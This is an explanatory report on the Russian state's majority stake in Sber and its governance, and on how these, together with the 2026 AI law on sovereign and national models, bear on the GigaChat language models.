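# Sber's state ownership and governance, and what they mean for GigaChat

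## What the Russian state owns in Sber and what that gives it

Sber (legally PJSC Sberbank) is the largest bank in Russia. It is the main lender to the Russian economy and has about 14,000 branches, according to the news agency AK&M, in *The Savings Bank intends to allocate 850.2 billion rubles* (2026). Herman Gref is its chief executive. The Russian state owns half of its share capital plus one share, and Russian and international investors own the rest. Sber also develops artificial intelligence, so its ownership bears on how far the state controls its models. A shareholder's power comes from votes and, less directly, from a claim on profits.

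GigaChat is Sber's family of large language models (programs that learn from very large bodies of text and generate text in reply) and the chatbot that runs on them. Sber launched it in April 2023 and presented the current generation, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026. Sber says, according to CNews's *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), that the model plans a task itself, carries it out, checks the result and corrects its errors, working for several hours if necessary. It works inside a harness, software that connects it to code, files, search, outside services and other models. Leading foreign models could already do this. *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* (Сергеева, 2026) reports that a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, runs agents that work this way on limited computing resources. Sber put GigaChat 4 into its own assistant and also released it to developers under the MIT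 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and run it. Any control the state has over Sber does not automatically extend to those copies.

### How the Finance Ministry came to hold the shares

Until 2020 Sber's controlling shareholder was the central bank, the Bank of Russia, which had held its stake since 1991. The Bank of Russia also supervises Russian banks, so it was regulating a bank it controlled. In February 2020 the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, announced that his ministry would buy the stake to "remove an issue of potential conflicts of interest", as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia to Tap 'Rainy Day Fund' to Buy Central Bank's Stake* (2020).

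The money came from the National Wealth Fund (also called the National Welfare Fund in some English texts), a reserve that the government builds from oil revenues and manages through the Finance Ministry. The fund already held stakes in three other big banks, VTB, Rosselkhozbank and Gazprombank, according to *Central Bank of Russia to sell its controlling stake in Sberbank* (2020) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. The fund paid for its Sber stake with foreign currency, which the Bank of Russia began selling on the domestic market on 19 March (Bank of Russia, 2020).

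President Putin signed the enabling act, Federal Law 50-FZ, on 18 March 2020, a week after parliament had heavily revised the bill. The first version provided for an offer to buy out Sber's minority shareholders. Legislators replaced that offer with a shareholders' agreement, reasoning that the state was the owner both before and after the sale, as Interfax explained in *Law on govt purchase of Sberbank stake comes in to effect* (2020). They also shortened the period for calculating the price from six months to one.

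That second change saved the fund a good deal of money. The ministry and the central bank signed the deal on 8 April and closed it on 10 April. The price was 189.44 roubles a share, the Moscow Exchange average between 9 March and 7 April, when the pandemic and a collapse in oil prices had lowered Russian share prices. The fund paid 2.139 trillion roubles, about $29 billion, for 11,293,474,000 shares, according to the joint statement in TASS's *Government acquires Sberbank shares from Central Bank for $29 bln* (2020). Earlier estimates had been around 2.5 trillion roubles.

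Filip Brokeš, writing in Obserwator Finansowy, questioned the official reason because the central bank went on controlling other banks, among them Otkritie and Trust. His argument is weakened by the fact that the central bank had taken those banks over in a rescue and planned to start selling them in 2021, as Aris (2020) noted in *Russia's central bank closes deal to sell Sberbank to finance ministry*. A second motive, raising money for the budget, is more convincing. The central bank had paid only 72.9 billion roubles for its Sber shares, so nearly the whole price was profit, and it hands most of its profit to the government. BOFIT, in *CBR sells majority stake in Sberbank to the Russian government* (2020), considered this transfer the deal's greatest value to the government, which could spend the returned money outside its usual fiscal rule. Brokeš cites an estimate that 1.55 trillion roubles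 would be returned. The exact sum is doubtful because the estimate assumes a flat 75% transfer of profit, while the revised law let the central bank keep 300 billion roubles and a further variable payment.

The central bank planned to keep a single share for one month and hand it over on 6 May 2020. It said it had to remain a shareholder to conclude the shareholders' agreement with the government. A shareholder table from Сбербанк (2021) shows that by 31 August 2020 the ministry held the full 50% plus one share and the central bank held none. The handover suggests, but does not prove, that the two sides concluded their agreement.

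Neither the notice that Sberbank (2020) sent to investors on the day of the sale nor the joint statement, as TASS reported it, contains terms on voting, strategy or a later resale. Siluanov did say that Sber's strategy would remain unchanged, according to XPRIMM's *RUSSIA SBERBANK shares will be sold to avoid conflict of interests*, but that assurance is not contractually binding. These sources don't give good grounds for claiming that the central bank kept a say over Sber's direction, or that the ministry promised not to interfere.

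### Half the capital, 52.32% of the votes

Sber has ordinary shares, which carry one vote each at the shareholders' meeting, and preferred shares, which normally carry no vote but give their holders a stronger claim to a dividend. The state bought only ordinary shares, so it holds a larger percentage of the votes than of the capital.

| Holder and type of share | Number of shares | Part of capital | Part of ordinary votes |
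|---|---|---|---|
| State, ordinary | 11,293,474,001 | 50% plus one share | 52.32% |
| Other investors, ordinary | 10,293,473,999 | 45.57% | 47.68% |
| Preferred | 1,000,000,000 | 4.43% | none |

The state owns 11,293,474,001 of Sber's 21,586,948,000 ordinary shares, which are the ones that vote, giving it 52.32% of the votes. Sber's table from 2021 and AK&M's report from April 2026 both list that number of ordinary shares and 1,000,000,000 preferred shares. At a nominal value of 3 roubles each, they add up to the 67.76 billion roubles of capital that AK&M reports. Sber's table puts the preferred shares at 4.96% of the capital, but its own counts give 4.43%.

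The state has a thin majority of the votes. Half of the ordinary shares is 10,793,474,000, so the state could sell exactly 500 million shares and still have one vote more than half. If it sold one more share, it would hold exactly half the votes and could no longer pass a decision that all other shareholders opposed. Those 500 million shares are 2.3% of the voting stock and about 4.4% of the state's holding, and were worth about 95 billion roubles at the 2020 price.

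Russian company law gives preferred shares a vote on reorganising or liquidating the company, and a vote on everything if the company fails to pay their set dividend in full. In those cases all 22,586,948,000 shares count, and the state has only one vote more than half. Its holding of ordinary shares, equal to 50% of the capital plus one share, is therefore the smallest that keeps a majority whether or not the preferred shares vote.

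### What the votes decide

The federal law *Об акционерных обществах* ("On Joint-Stock Companies", 1995) sets the general rules for shareholders' meetings, though special legislation can vary them for banks. A meeting needs a quorum of more than half the votes. The state can form that quorum alone, while all the other ordinary shareholders together can form one only at a repeat meeting, which the company calls after a first meeting has failed and which needs just 30% of the votes.

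Most decisions at a shareholders' meeting need a simple majority of the votes present, including those on the annual accounts, the auditor, the directors' pay and the dividend. The state has enough votes to decide these alone. The one legal limit on its power over the dividend is that the meeting may not approve more than the supervisory board has recommended.

Shareholders' most important vote is for the supervisory board, which oversees the bank's management. Russian law requires cumulative voting for this election instead of a simple majority. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder may give them all to one candidate. To be sure of *k* seats on a board of *n*, a bloc needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the shares voting. On a board of ten, for example, minority investors with a little over 9% could secure one seat. The state would be sure of six seats if turnout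 stayed below about 96%, but of only five at full turnout if its opponents coordinated perfectly. Such coordination is unlikely among the shareholders of a bank this size, but the rule still means that a majority stake alone does not let the state fill every seat.

A few decisions need three-quarters of the votes present, including amending the charter (the company's founding rules), merging, splitting or liquidating the company, and fixing how many new shares it may issue. The state holds 52.32% of all ordinary votes, so it falls short if every shareholder votes. When only ordinary shares vote, it reaches three-quarters by itself once turnout drops below about 70%. To block a charter amendment, opponents must therefore bring a little over 17% of all votes to the meeting, which is more than a third of the votes the state doesn't hold.

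It is hard to judge whether they could. In March 2021 foreign companies and funds held 44.37% of Sber's capital, Russian companies 1.92% and private investors 3.71%. Those figures predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed, so they are a poor guide to who votes today. If a large share of the foreign holders no longer vote, the state's share of the votes cast is much closer to three-quarters than its 52.32% stake.

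Minority shareholders also have some rights that do not depend on winning a vote. Holders of 2% of the voting shares can put items on the agenda of the annual meeting and nominate candidates for the board, and holders of 10% can demand an extraordinary meeting. Those who oppose a reorganisation, or a charter change that cuts their rights, can require the company to buy back their shares. A softer protection is the advice that the central bank and the Finance Ministry, Sber's controlling shareholder, gave listed state companies in October 2025 to take retail investors' interests into account, as the Bank of Russia set out in *Communication between state-owned public companies and retail investors* (2025).

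The Finance Ministry can use its shares to influence GigaChat only indirectly, through the people it helps elect to the supervisory board. A Russian shareholders' meeting may decide only the matters that the law assigns to it, and these do not include how a chatbot should answer questions. The ministry therefore cannot propose a resolution on the model's training data or refusals and pass it with its 52.32%.

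### What the stake earns

The state's shares in Sber bring the federal budget about 425.09 billion roubles in dividends for 2025, which is half of the total payout plus the dividend on one share. *Два крупнейших банка страны провели годовые собрания акционеров* (2026), in the government newspaper Российская газета, reports that shareholders approved the total of 850.17 billion roubles on 30 June 2026. The dividend is the largest in Sber's history and equals half of the bank's record net profit of 1.705 trillion. Ordinary and preferred shares each receive 37.64 roubles.

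The payout follows the Finance Ministry's policy of pressing state companies to distribute at least half of their profits, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Approves Record $10Bln Dividend Payout* (2025). But VTB, in which the state owns 74.45%, paid out only a quarter of its profit for 2025 because its supervisory board wanted to keep more capital in the bank.

The state receives more from Sber in taxes than in dividends. Gref told reporters in February 2026, according to TASS, that the Sber group had paid 543.3 billion roubles of income tax in 2025 and over 948 billion in taxes and social insurance contributions altogether. Adding the state's half of the dividend paid that year, he put the budget's total receipts from Sber at more than 1.3 trillion roubles. The state received only its share of the dividend, roughly 393 billion roubles or 29% of the total, because it was a shareholder,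 since a wholly private Sber would owe the same taxes.

Sber pays out half of its profit in dividends, and half of those go to the state. Every rouble that AI spending takes off Sber's net profit therefore costs the budget about 25 kopecks, and every rouble that AI adds brings in the same amount. This gives the ministry a financial interest in whether GigaChat makes money. Gref says the balance is strongly positive. He said at the June meeting that Sber had earned about 450 billion roubles from adopting AI in 2025 and that the effect could reach 550 billion in 2026. Those are management's estimates for all uses of AI across the group, and they do not show what GigaChat itself earns.

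### Whether the state might sell

No serving official has announced a plan to reduce the state's holding in Sber. On 21 September 2026 Finance Minister Siluanov named Aeroflot, Sheremetyevo airport and the port of Novorossiysk as the large state assets up for sale and said the ministry planned no other large sales for now, as Казаков reported in *Минфин не планирует новых крупных продаж акций госкомпаний, заявил Силуанов* (2026). His deputy Alexei Moiseev said the same day that the ministry would not sell state companies cheaply, according to РИА Новости's *Минфин не намерен по дешевке продавать госкомпании, заявил Моисеев* (2026).

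Gref has sounded keener on a sale. On 8 October he argued that privatisation could help cover the budget deficit and that buyers would be found for part of the state's Sber shares too, but added that there were no such plans yet (The Moscow Times, *«Я бы сам проинвестировал». Греф призвал провести приватизацию для покрытия дефицита бюджета*, 2026). The draft budget for 2027–2029 provides for only 3.5 billion roubles from share sales, a small fraction of what even the 500 million spare shares would fetch. This does not rule out a larger sale, because the Kremlin has decided on the large privatisations of recent years separately.

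A remark by VTB's chief executive, Andrei Kostin, may be the better guide to whether the state will sell Sber shares. He said in the summer of 2026 that the state did not intend to give up control of VTB and so had to keep 50% plus one share. The state still owns somewhat more than that in VTB, but it owns exactly that much of Sber, so if the government applies the same rule to Sber, it cannot sell any shares.

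## Who decides on Sber's AI strategy

Sber's management, led by Herman Gref, appears to set the bank's AI strategy, and the state mostly approves what management proposes. That approval still matters because the state can replace the managers. Formal authority inside Sber runs from the shareholders to the supervisory board and then to the executive board, a group of senior managers chaired by Gref. President Putin and his officials have no formal role in that chain, but they make national AI policy, and Gref deals with them in person.

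### The supervisory board

On 30 June 2026 shareholders elected 14 people to the supervisory board, half of them independent directors, according to NewsProm's *Акционеры Сбера утвердили рекордные в истории банка дивиденды* (2026). The article names only the chair, Anton Siluanov, who was finance minister at the time, so a representative of the largest shareholder also chairs the board.

Under the Russian corporate governance code, directors are independent if they have no significant ties to the company, its large shareholders, its main business partners and competitors, or the state. The seven seats not held by independent directors go to officials, managers and others with such ties. The law on joint-stock companies lets executive board members hold at most a quarter of the supervisory board's seats, or three at Sber, and bars the chief executive from chairing the supervisory board. At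 least four of the seven seats therefore go to people outside the executive board.

Seven of Sber's 14 directors are independent, which is probably more than the minority shareholders could have forced on the state. Under cumulative voting, the state's 52.32% of the votes guarantees it seven seats if every shareholder votes, eight if turnout is below about 98%, and eleven if turnout is 70%. Full turnout is very unlikely because Sber has more than 2.4 million shareholders. The state could almost certainly have given officials a majority of the seats, but it chose not to. The independent directors may well use their own judgement, but at least one of them holds a seat that the state could have filled with someone else.

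By law, the board of a Russian company sets its priority lines of business, while the executives run it from day to day. A three-year AI plan would therefore normally go to the board, while the executives would decide how to train the next version of GigaChat.

Sber's board recently approved two proposals that came from management. In December 2025 it approved a request to the Bank of Russia to let Sber move assets blocked by sanctions into a separate company. A month earlier Sber's finance chief, Taras Skvortsov, had said that management was bringing the matter to the board and expected a decision by the end of the year, according to Interfax's *Sberbank's supervisory board approves filing petition with Central Bank of Russia* (2025). In November 2026 the board approved a new deputy chairman of the executive board, whom Gref had proposed. The board can still influence what management proposes,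 since managers have little reason to propose something they know it would reject.

The state's strongest formal power is over who manages Sber. The law lets shareholders appoint and dismiss the chief executive unless the company's charter gives that task to the board. If the shareholders decide, the state alone has enough votes to remove Gref. If the board decides, the state can use the same simple majority to dismiss the whole board and elect a new one, again by cumulative voting.

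Outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the board discusses GigaChat. Russia has temporarily allowed banks to withhold certain information, and Sber used that right for the December 2025 meeting, disclosing that the board had met but not its agenda. Interfax learned of the blocked assets from a source before the press service confirmed this. The lack of a published board decision on GigaChat is therefore weak evidence that the board left the matter to management.

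### Gref and the executive board

Gref has led Sber since 2007 and came to it from the government. He was minister of economic development and trade from 2000 to 2007, and before that first deputy minister of state property, according to GlobalData's *Sberbank Rossii*. In the 1990s he managed municipal property in St Petersburg, where Putin was then a senior city official.

Gref doesn't regard his job at Sber as state service. In October 2026 he told a conference at Sber's corporate university that the greatest moment of his life was still when the president "let me go" from government, as RT's *Греф назвал уход с государственной службы величайшим моментом своей жизни* (2026) reported. He credits Putin with his release and says he is still grateful for it, which also shows how personal the arrangement was.

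Gref presents AI as central to how Sber makes money. When the bank reported its record profit for 2025, he called the integration of AI "a key driver of our growth", according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026). At the shareholders' meeting in June he promised to keep investing in AI and described that investment as a contribution to the whole Russian economy. In his statement on the same occasion, as NewsProm printed it, Siluanov instead called Sber a strategic development institution, praised its reliability and said that the state's dividend would help to pay for priority government programmes. Two statements about a dividend are weak evidence, but they fit a division of labour in which the chair looks after the state's income and the chief executive looks after technology.

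Gref has much more access to Putin than company law would give a bank's chief executive. The two met in the Kremlin in September 2026 to discuss Sber's current work and future projects. On 14 October Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity with the director of the FSB security service, the central bank governor and several ministers. After the press left, he asked Gref to speak first, according to Vesti's *Греф начал закрытую часть совещания Путина по кибербезопасности* (2026). A chief executive with this access can settle a question about AI with the president before it reaches the supervisory board, and can receive requests from him that no shareholder has voted on.

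### The presidential commission on AI

Since February 2026 the state and the AI companies have met mainly through a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. Its job is to define strategic approaches to state AI policy and coordinate the work of government bodies, the Bank of Russia and other organisations. Its members include officials and representatives of companies, among them Sber and Yandex, Sber's main Russian rival in AI, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). The commission is not tasked with approving Sber's budget or appointing its managers, so it influences the bank through national policy.

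Photographs in the President of Russia's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show Gref at the commission's second meeting on 15 July 2026, along with Siluanov, the ministers for industry and digital development, the head of the online retailer Wildberries and an adviser to the chief executive of Yandex. Gref most likely holds Sber's seat, though his attendance does not prove that he is a member. Siluanov, who chairs Sber's supervisory board, also takes part in discussions of national AI policy as a minister.

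Sber also had a part in the commission's origins. Putin ordered its creation after a November 2025 conference called "Journey into the World of Artificial Intelligence", which Sber organises every year. A list of presidential instructions followed on 3 January 2026, including one for a national plan to introduce AI in industry, social services and government between 2027 and 2030, federally and in the regions.

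The commission reviewed progress on that plan at its first meeting, on 15 May. It also made decisions on promoting Russian AI abroad, and its participants ranked Sber's and Yandex's products among the best in the world, according to the Kremlin's account. That praise is weak evidence of technical quality, because both companies are represented on the commission, but it shows how close the state's AI planners are to the two main suppliers. Sber hopes to sell AI to the Russian state and has a say in planning how much the state will use.

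The regions are building the same structure, and by November 2026, 89 of them had AI commissions under their governors, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*. The office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko also said that the government would soon update the national AI strategy, whose key measure of success is an economic effect of 11.2 trillion roubles. Gref also reports Sber's AI results as roubles of economic effect, so he can easily present the bank's work as progress towards the government's target.

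### Dmitry Grigorenko's move to Sber

Dmitry Grigorenko, who co-chaired the commission at its first two meetings, has since moved to Sber. He spent much of his career in the tax service and became deputy prime minister and chief of the government staff in January 2020. His responsibilities included large digital projects. Kommersant reported that in July 2026 he signed an order making AI a separate area of work for the government staff, with one new unit to introduce AI in the economy and another to use it within the staff.

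Putin relieved Grigorenko of his government posts on 22 October. Immediately afterwards, Sber announced that it would nominate him as deputy chairman of its executive board, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Deputy PM Grigorenko Nominated as Sberbank Deputy Board Chairman* (2026). The timing suggests that the bank and the Kremlin had agreed on the move in advance. Irina Okladnikova took over the government staff, which coordinates AI within the government. She had been first deputy minister at the finance ministry, which holds Sber's shares. On 26 November Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair of the commission in Grigorenko's place.

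The supervisory board approved Grigorenko's candidacy for deputy chairman in November, but he cannot take up the post until the Bank of Russia also consents. Kommersant wrote on 26 November that he had become deputy chairman, though the report it linked to covers only the board's approval. The central bank also vets senior appointments at private banks, so this check on Sber's management does not depend on the state's shares.

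Kommersant reported that Grigorenko will oversee Sber's relations with the federal government and the regions, including digitalisation and the use of AI in the public sector. Gref said the appointment would help develop Sber's "systemic dialogue with the state and regions". Grigorenko's job looks more like winning government customers than supervising how Sber builds GigaChat. Sber seems to have hired someone who knows how the state buys and regulates AI from recently running part of that work.

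His role may be larger than Sber has said. Sources close to the Kremlin and in the technology industry told the business daily Vedomosti that he could take charge of Sber's entire digital agenda, according to The Moscow Times. If that happens, a man who was making the government's AI policy until October 2026 will have authority over GigaChat.

### The strategy to 2029 and the cost of a model

Little of this process is visible from outside, and Sber's new strategy is an example. Interfax reported that on 12 November 2026 the bank published its outlook for 2027 and the financial targets of its strategy to 2029. Management would normally draft such a strategy and then need the board's approval, because the board decides a company's priorities. Sber had announced the board's decision on Grigorenko the day before. The board may have approved the strategy at the same meeting, but the dates alone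 don't establish that.

Even if the board's vote were published, we would not know who had decided the AI part of the strategy, because the board might have asked for larger investment or simply accepted management's figures. Gref promised in June to keep investing in AI, more than four months before Sber announced the strategy's targets. This suggests that management had settled on the general direction by June, but we can't tell from his promise how much Sber planned to spend.

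A single model costs little by Sber's standards. Outside experts put the development of the new model at 4–6 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), published three days before Sber presented GigaChat 4. That is roughly one day of Sber's 2025 net profit, which averaged about 4.7 billion roubles a day, and 0.5–0.7% of the dividend for that year. If the whole amount had come out of net profit, the state's dividend would have been 1–1.5 billion roubles smaller.

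Sber's total spending on AI must be much higher, because it also pays for computing equipment, staff and running its models for millions of customers. Gref's figure of 450 billion roubles for 2025 measures the benefit of AI, not total spending. The model's estimated cost is small enough that the Finance Ministry has little financial reason to argue over it, and management could plausibly commit the money without a dispute over the dividend. A large data centre programme would be different, because it could reduce the profit that the budget relies on.

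### Does the state direct the work or ratify it?

Putin has given the best evidence that management took the lead. On 26 November 2026, after that year's Sber conference, he thanked Gref and the bank for taking on AI on their own initiative, "without any instructions", and for then drawing ministries and agencies into the work. The news agency Prime published the remarks, which were compliments at the company's own event and not a careful history. But a president has no obvious reason to play down the state's part in a success, and the account fits what happened a year earlier, when a Sber conference led to the presidential commission.

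Management also kept the lead after Sber changed owners in 2020. Gref stayed on, Siluanov said at the time of the sale that the strategy would not change, and Sber launched GigaChat three years later. If the ministry had bought the shares to take over Sber's technology policy, it would probably have brought in new management or at least announced a new course.

The argument that the state directs Sber's AI strategy rests more on later events than on Sber's initial move into AI. In 2026 alone, the Kremlin and the government set up the commission, created AI units in the government staff and began work on a national plan for 2027–2030. These steps give officials more ways to tell Sber what they want, but most of them also apply to Yandex, in which the state has no controlling stake. If the state sold its Sber shares, it would keep these means of influence over GigaChat but lose the power to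 dismiss Gref.

The best test of who decides would be a dispute in which Gref wanted one thing for GigaChat and the state wanted another. None of the decisions described here involved such a dispute. Putin wants strong Russian AI and Gref wants to build and sell it, so their interests have largely coincided. This makes it hard to tell whether the state directs Sber's AI strategy or only approves it. A dispute could also happen without the public learning of it, because Sber has the right to withhold board agendas.

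On this evidence, Gref's management probably sets the AI strategy and the state then approves it. But Gref chooses among options he expects the Kremlin to accept, and he knows the state can replace him, so the state can influence his choices without giving an order.

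## GigaChat as a national champion under the 2026 AI law

Russia's Federal Law 243-FZ, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, promises state support to developers whose AI models meet conditions on ownership, technology and content. GigaChat is a strong candidate for that support, so Sber looks like a national champion, a company the state favours so that the country has its own supplier in a strategic industry. But the law does not reserve that role for Sber or for state-owned companies.

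The law covers large foundation models, which are programs that perform many different intellectual tasks at a human level or above, serve as a basis for other software and have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, and its smaller version has 37 billion. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) give GigaChat and YandexGPT as the Russian examples in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*.

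The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The two special statuses for Russian models, "sovereign" and "national", and their accompanying duties take effect on 1 March 2027. The authorities had set no penalties by August, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

### How the government softened the draft

The government's first draft, from March 2026, would have regulated AI in general. It would have required developers of the favoured models to train them only on data of Russian origin and employ only Russian citizens to build them. Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company, objected, as did the power grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the retail and advertising group Wildberries and Russ, and several trade associations. They warned that such rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time to launch products,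 as Antipov (2026) reported in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*. They reasoned that every Russian system uses foreign components and open datasets, and that too little Russian text is openly available.

Some of the opposition came from Rosneft and Rosseti, which the state controls. As users of AI, they wanted cheap, capable systems more than purely Russian ones.

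The data rule would almost certainly have excluded GigaChat 4 as well. Sber trained it on web pages, code, electronic documents and mathematical problems, including texts in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and other languages besides Russian.

By June the government had cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and renamed it a law on "supporting" AI. It removed the rules on Russian data and Russian staff, along with compulsory labelling of AI-generated content. The drafters also dropped provisions on liability and a ban on cross-border AI services, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the new version on 8 July.

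Some of this may return in later legislation. In July, the law firm Firm.One wrote in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that work on other AI laws was continuing, and cited the original bill as an example.

### The conditions for each status

A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage of its development. A national model may contain foreign parts if a Russian developer decides how the finished model works. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out most of the conditions below. The minimum computing power requirement comes from draft rules published by the Ministry of Digital Development on 27 November and described by Коммерсантъ in *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026).

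| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the developer | More than 50% of votes held by the Russian state, by Russian citizens with no other nationality, or by entities they control | The same |
| Development | The Russian developer determines the model's characteristics at every stage | The Russian developer determines its essential characteristics |
| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
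| Foreign components | No express permission | Allowed under an open licence |
| Data centres | In Russia, with Russian owners | The same |
| Content | Must pass the values check | The same |
| Computing power (draft) | At least 4 exaflops in each cluster used | At least 1 exaflop in each cluster used |

The 2026 law gives the state's stake in Sber a new value to GigaChat, because the state's 52.32% of the votes meets the ownership condition without any other shareholder. If the state sold its majority, Sber would have to show that qualifying Russian owners controlled the company. That could be difficult because Sber has so many shareholders, and it is uncertain whether unconnected investors would be counted together.

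The condition on data centres should also be easy for Sber to meet. It concerns where the developer processes users' requests and stores data, and any data centre Sber owns in Russia qualifies because Sber counts as a Russian owner. The rules would have to treat Sber's own service separately from copies of GigaChat 4 that other people run abroad, or an openly released model could hardly qualify.

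Reproducibility is harder to judge from outside. Denuo notes that the developer must be able to reproduce even the model's initial coefficients, the values from which training starts. A company that started with somebody else's trained model normally couldn't do this. Sber described its GigaChat 3 models as trained from scratch, according to Business Report's *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (2025). With GigaChat 4, it published the base model and intermediate results of training, which is good evidence that it ran the training itself. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the training without the training data, but the law only requires Sber to be able to repeat it.

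Most of the doubt about sovereign status concerns foreign components. GigaChat 4 handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek that picks out the most relevant parts of earlier text so the model does not have to process all of it each time. Sber's page for the previous flagship, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists Multi-head Latent Attention, another DeepSeek technique. Using these published techniques is not evidence that Sber copied a trained model. If officials counted every foreign technique as a foreign component, probably no modern language model could be sovereign. A sensible rule would separate published methods from borrowed weights (a model's trained parameters).

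Sber appears able to meet the computing minimum. GigaChat 4 uses about 41 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens. Training usually takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. Running at 40% of peak speed, a four-exaflop cluster (four quintillion calculations a second at peak) would need about five weeks, and a one-exaflop cluster about 20. Sber could have trained the model on either, so the estimate does not prove that it has the larger one.

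Under the draft rules, even a model that meets every technical condition needs the government's approval. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences gets unlimited access to the model and tests it for the values check. The ministry then examines the application and sends it to the security bodies for clearance, and a government commission decides, as Sostav reported in *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). A private developer would go through the same steps, so the approval process gives the state a means of pressure on GigaChat that does not depend on its stake in Sber.

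In June, unnamed sources told the Russian press that Sber's model met the criteria for sovereign status. *Весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (Церковный, 2026) reports that the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones on the register in spring 2027. One of the two is probably Sber's, though the same developer could have made both.

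### What Sber would gain

State support goes only to models with one of the two statuses. The government will choose the measures, which may include money, property, guarantees and information. In August, *Промпт перемен* (Известия, 2026) listed simpler paperwork and data-centre rental among the plans.

Given Sber's record profit, money is probably the least important of these benefits. Applying for a status is cheap. The ministry estimates that the new checks will cost all developers a total of 498 million roubles over six years. Even if Sber paid the entire sum, it would be about a tenth of the estimated cost of developing GigaChat 4.

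State data is harder to buy, but developers of sovereign and national models will be able to use existing government datasets and request new ones. The draft rules exclude personal data and legally protected secrets, so Sber would not get citizens' files this way. The remaining data could still help a model meant to work in Russian public administration.

The copyright exemption may be worth more. From March 2027 it will let developers train sovereign and national models, but no others, on protected works without the owners' consent, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly accessible without technical barriers. Denuo expects this use to be free. The exemption came too late for GigaChat 4's original training, but it would reduce the legal risk of training later versions.

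The largest potential benefit is a protected market, because the law lets the government name uses in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The official reason is safety in sensitive areas such as government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Officials have described the likely areas in different ways:

- In June the office of Dmitry Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, spoke mainly of critical infrastructure, as Капранов (2026) reported in *Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ*.
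- In August education and state services were to come first, according to Vedomosti's *В РФ определили первые отрасли для приоритетного внедрения суверенных ИИ-моделей* (2026).
- In November Shadaev named education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure.

These statements concern priority, which is weaker than a legal ban on other models. A ban would also take effect slowly, because models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027 may stay there until 1 September 2032, provided the data remains in Russia. A ministry running a Chinese open model on Russian servers by 1 March 2027 could keep it for another five and a half years. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to get their models into government offices before that date. At Sber, Grigorenko is due to take on that task, though his move there doesn't show that he wrote the rules to suit the bank.

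Protection matters because GigaChat 4 has strong foreign competitors that anyone can download. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that GigaChat 4 scored 71.26% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. DeepSeek 4.1 scored 61.80% and the French model Mistral 4 Large scored 77.78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 23.91% and DeepSeek scored 43.42%. A Russian ministry choosing on quality alone might well prefer a foreign model for some work.

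State favour also brings a risk for Sber. Firm.One warns that the competition authority could treat the developers of protected models as dominant companies. Sber would then have to avoid imposing unfair terms on rivals or refusing without good reason to share large datasets.

### Why Sber released GigaChat 4 openly

The MIT licence lets even Sber's competitors sell products built on its largest model. National prestige is an obvious motive for giving the model away. The release shows a Russian company can build a very large model, and it gives Russian organisations a domestic one to run on their own servers. It also lets people abroad use GigaChat without signing a contract with a sanctioned bank.

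The way Sber released the models shows a commercial motive. Its example set-up for the full model uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators each, and a total of 1,280 gigabytes of graphics memory. Few companies have such equipment to spare, so many that like the free model will find it easier to pay Sber to run it. The 37-billion-parameter version, which Sber demonstrated on a single H100, has a special licence that is more restrictive than MIT. If Sber cared only about spreading Russian AI, it would have given the smaller model the freer licence, since far more people can run it.

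Sber also began releasing open models before the law. It published the weights of two GigaChat 3 models in November 2025, four months before the government's first draft, so the law's benefits can't have been the original reason for releasing them.

The release even helps Sber's rivals qualify for state support. A national model may contain other large models, Russian or foreign, if they have an open licence. A Russian company could therefore take GigaChat 4, change its essential characteristics and apply for national status. Sber would lose some customers, but GigaChat would become the base for other Russian models, which suits the state's wish for independence and Sber's wish to set the standard.

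### Foreign customers and foreign chips

The law aims partly to make Russian AI more competitive abroad, and the presidential commission has discussed promoting it there. Countries that want their own AI are a natural market because they could run GigaChat 4 in their own data centres and retrain it for their own languages, without depending on an American or Chinese service.

Such customers would bring the Russian state influence and Sber revenue from outside Russia. But the model is free, so Sber would have to charge for installation, adaptation and support. It would also compete with DeepSeek and Mistral, which customers can use without dealing with a sanctioned Russian bank. Sber's commercial case for exports therefore looks weaker than the state's political one.

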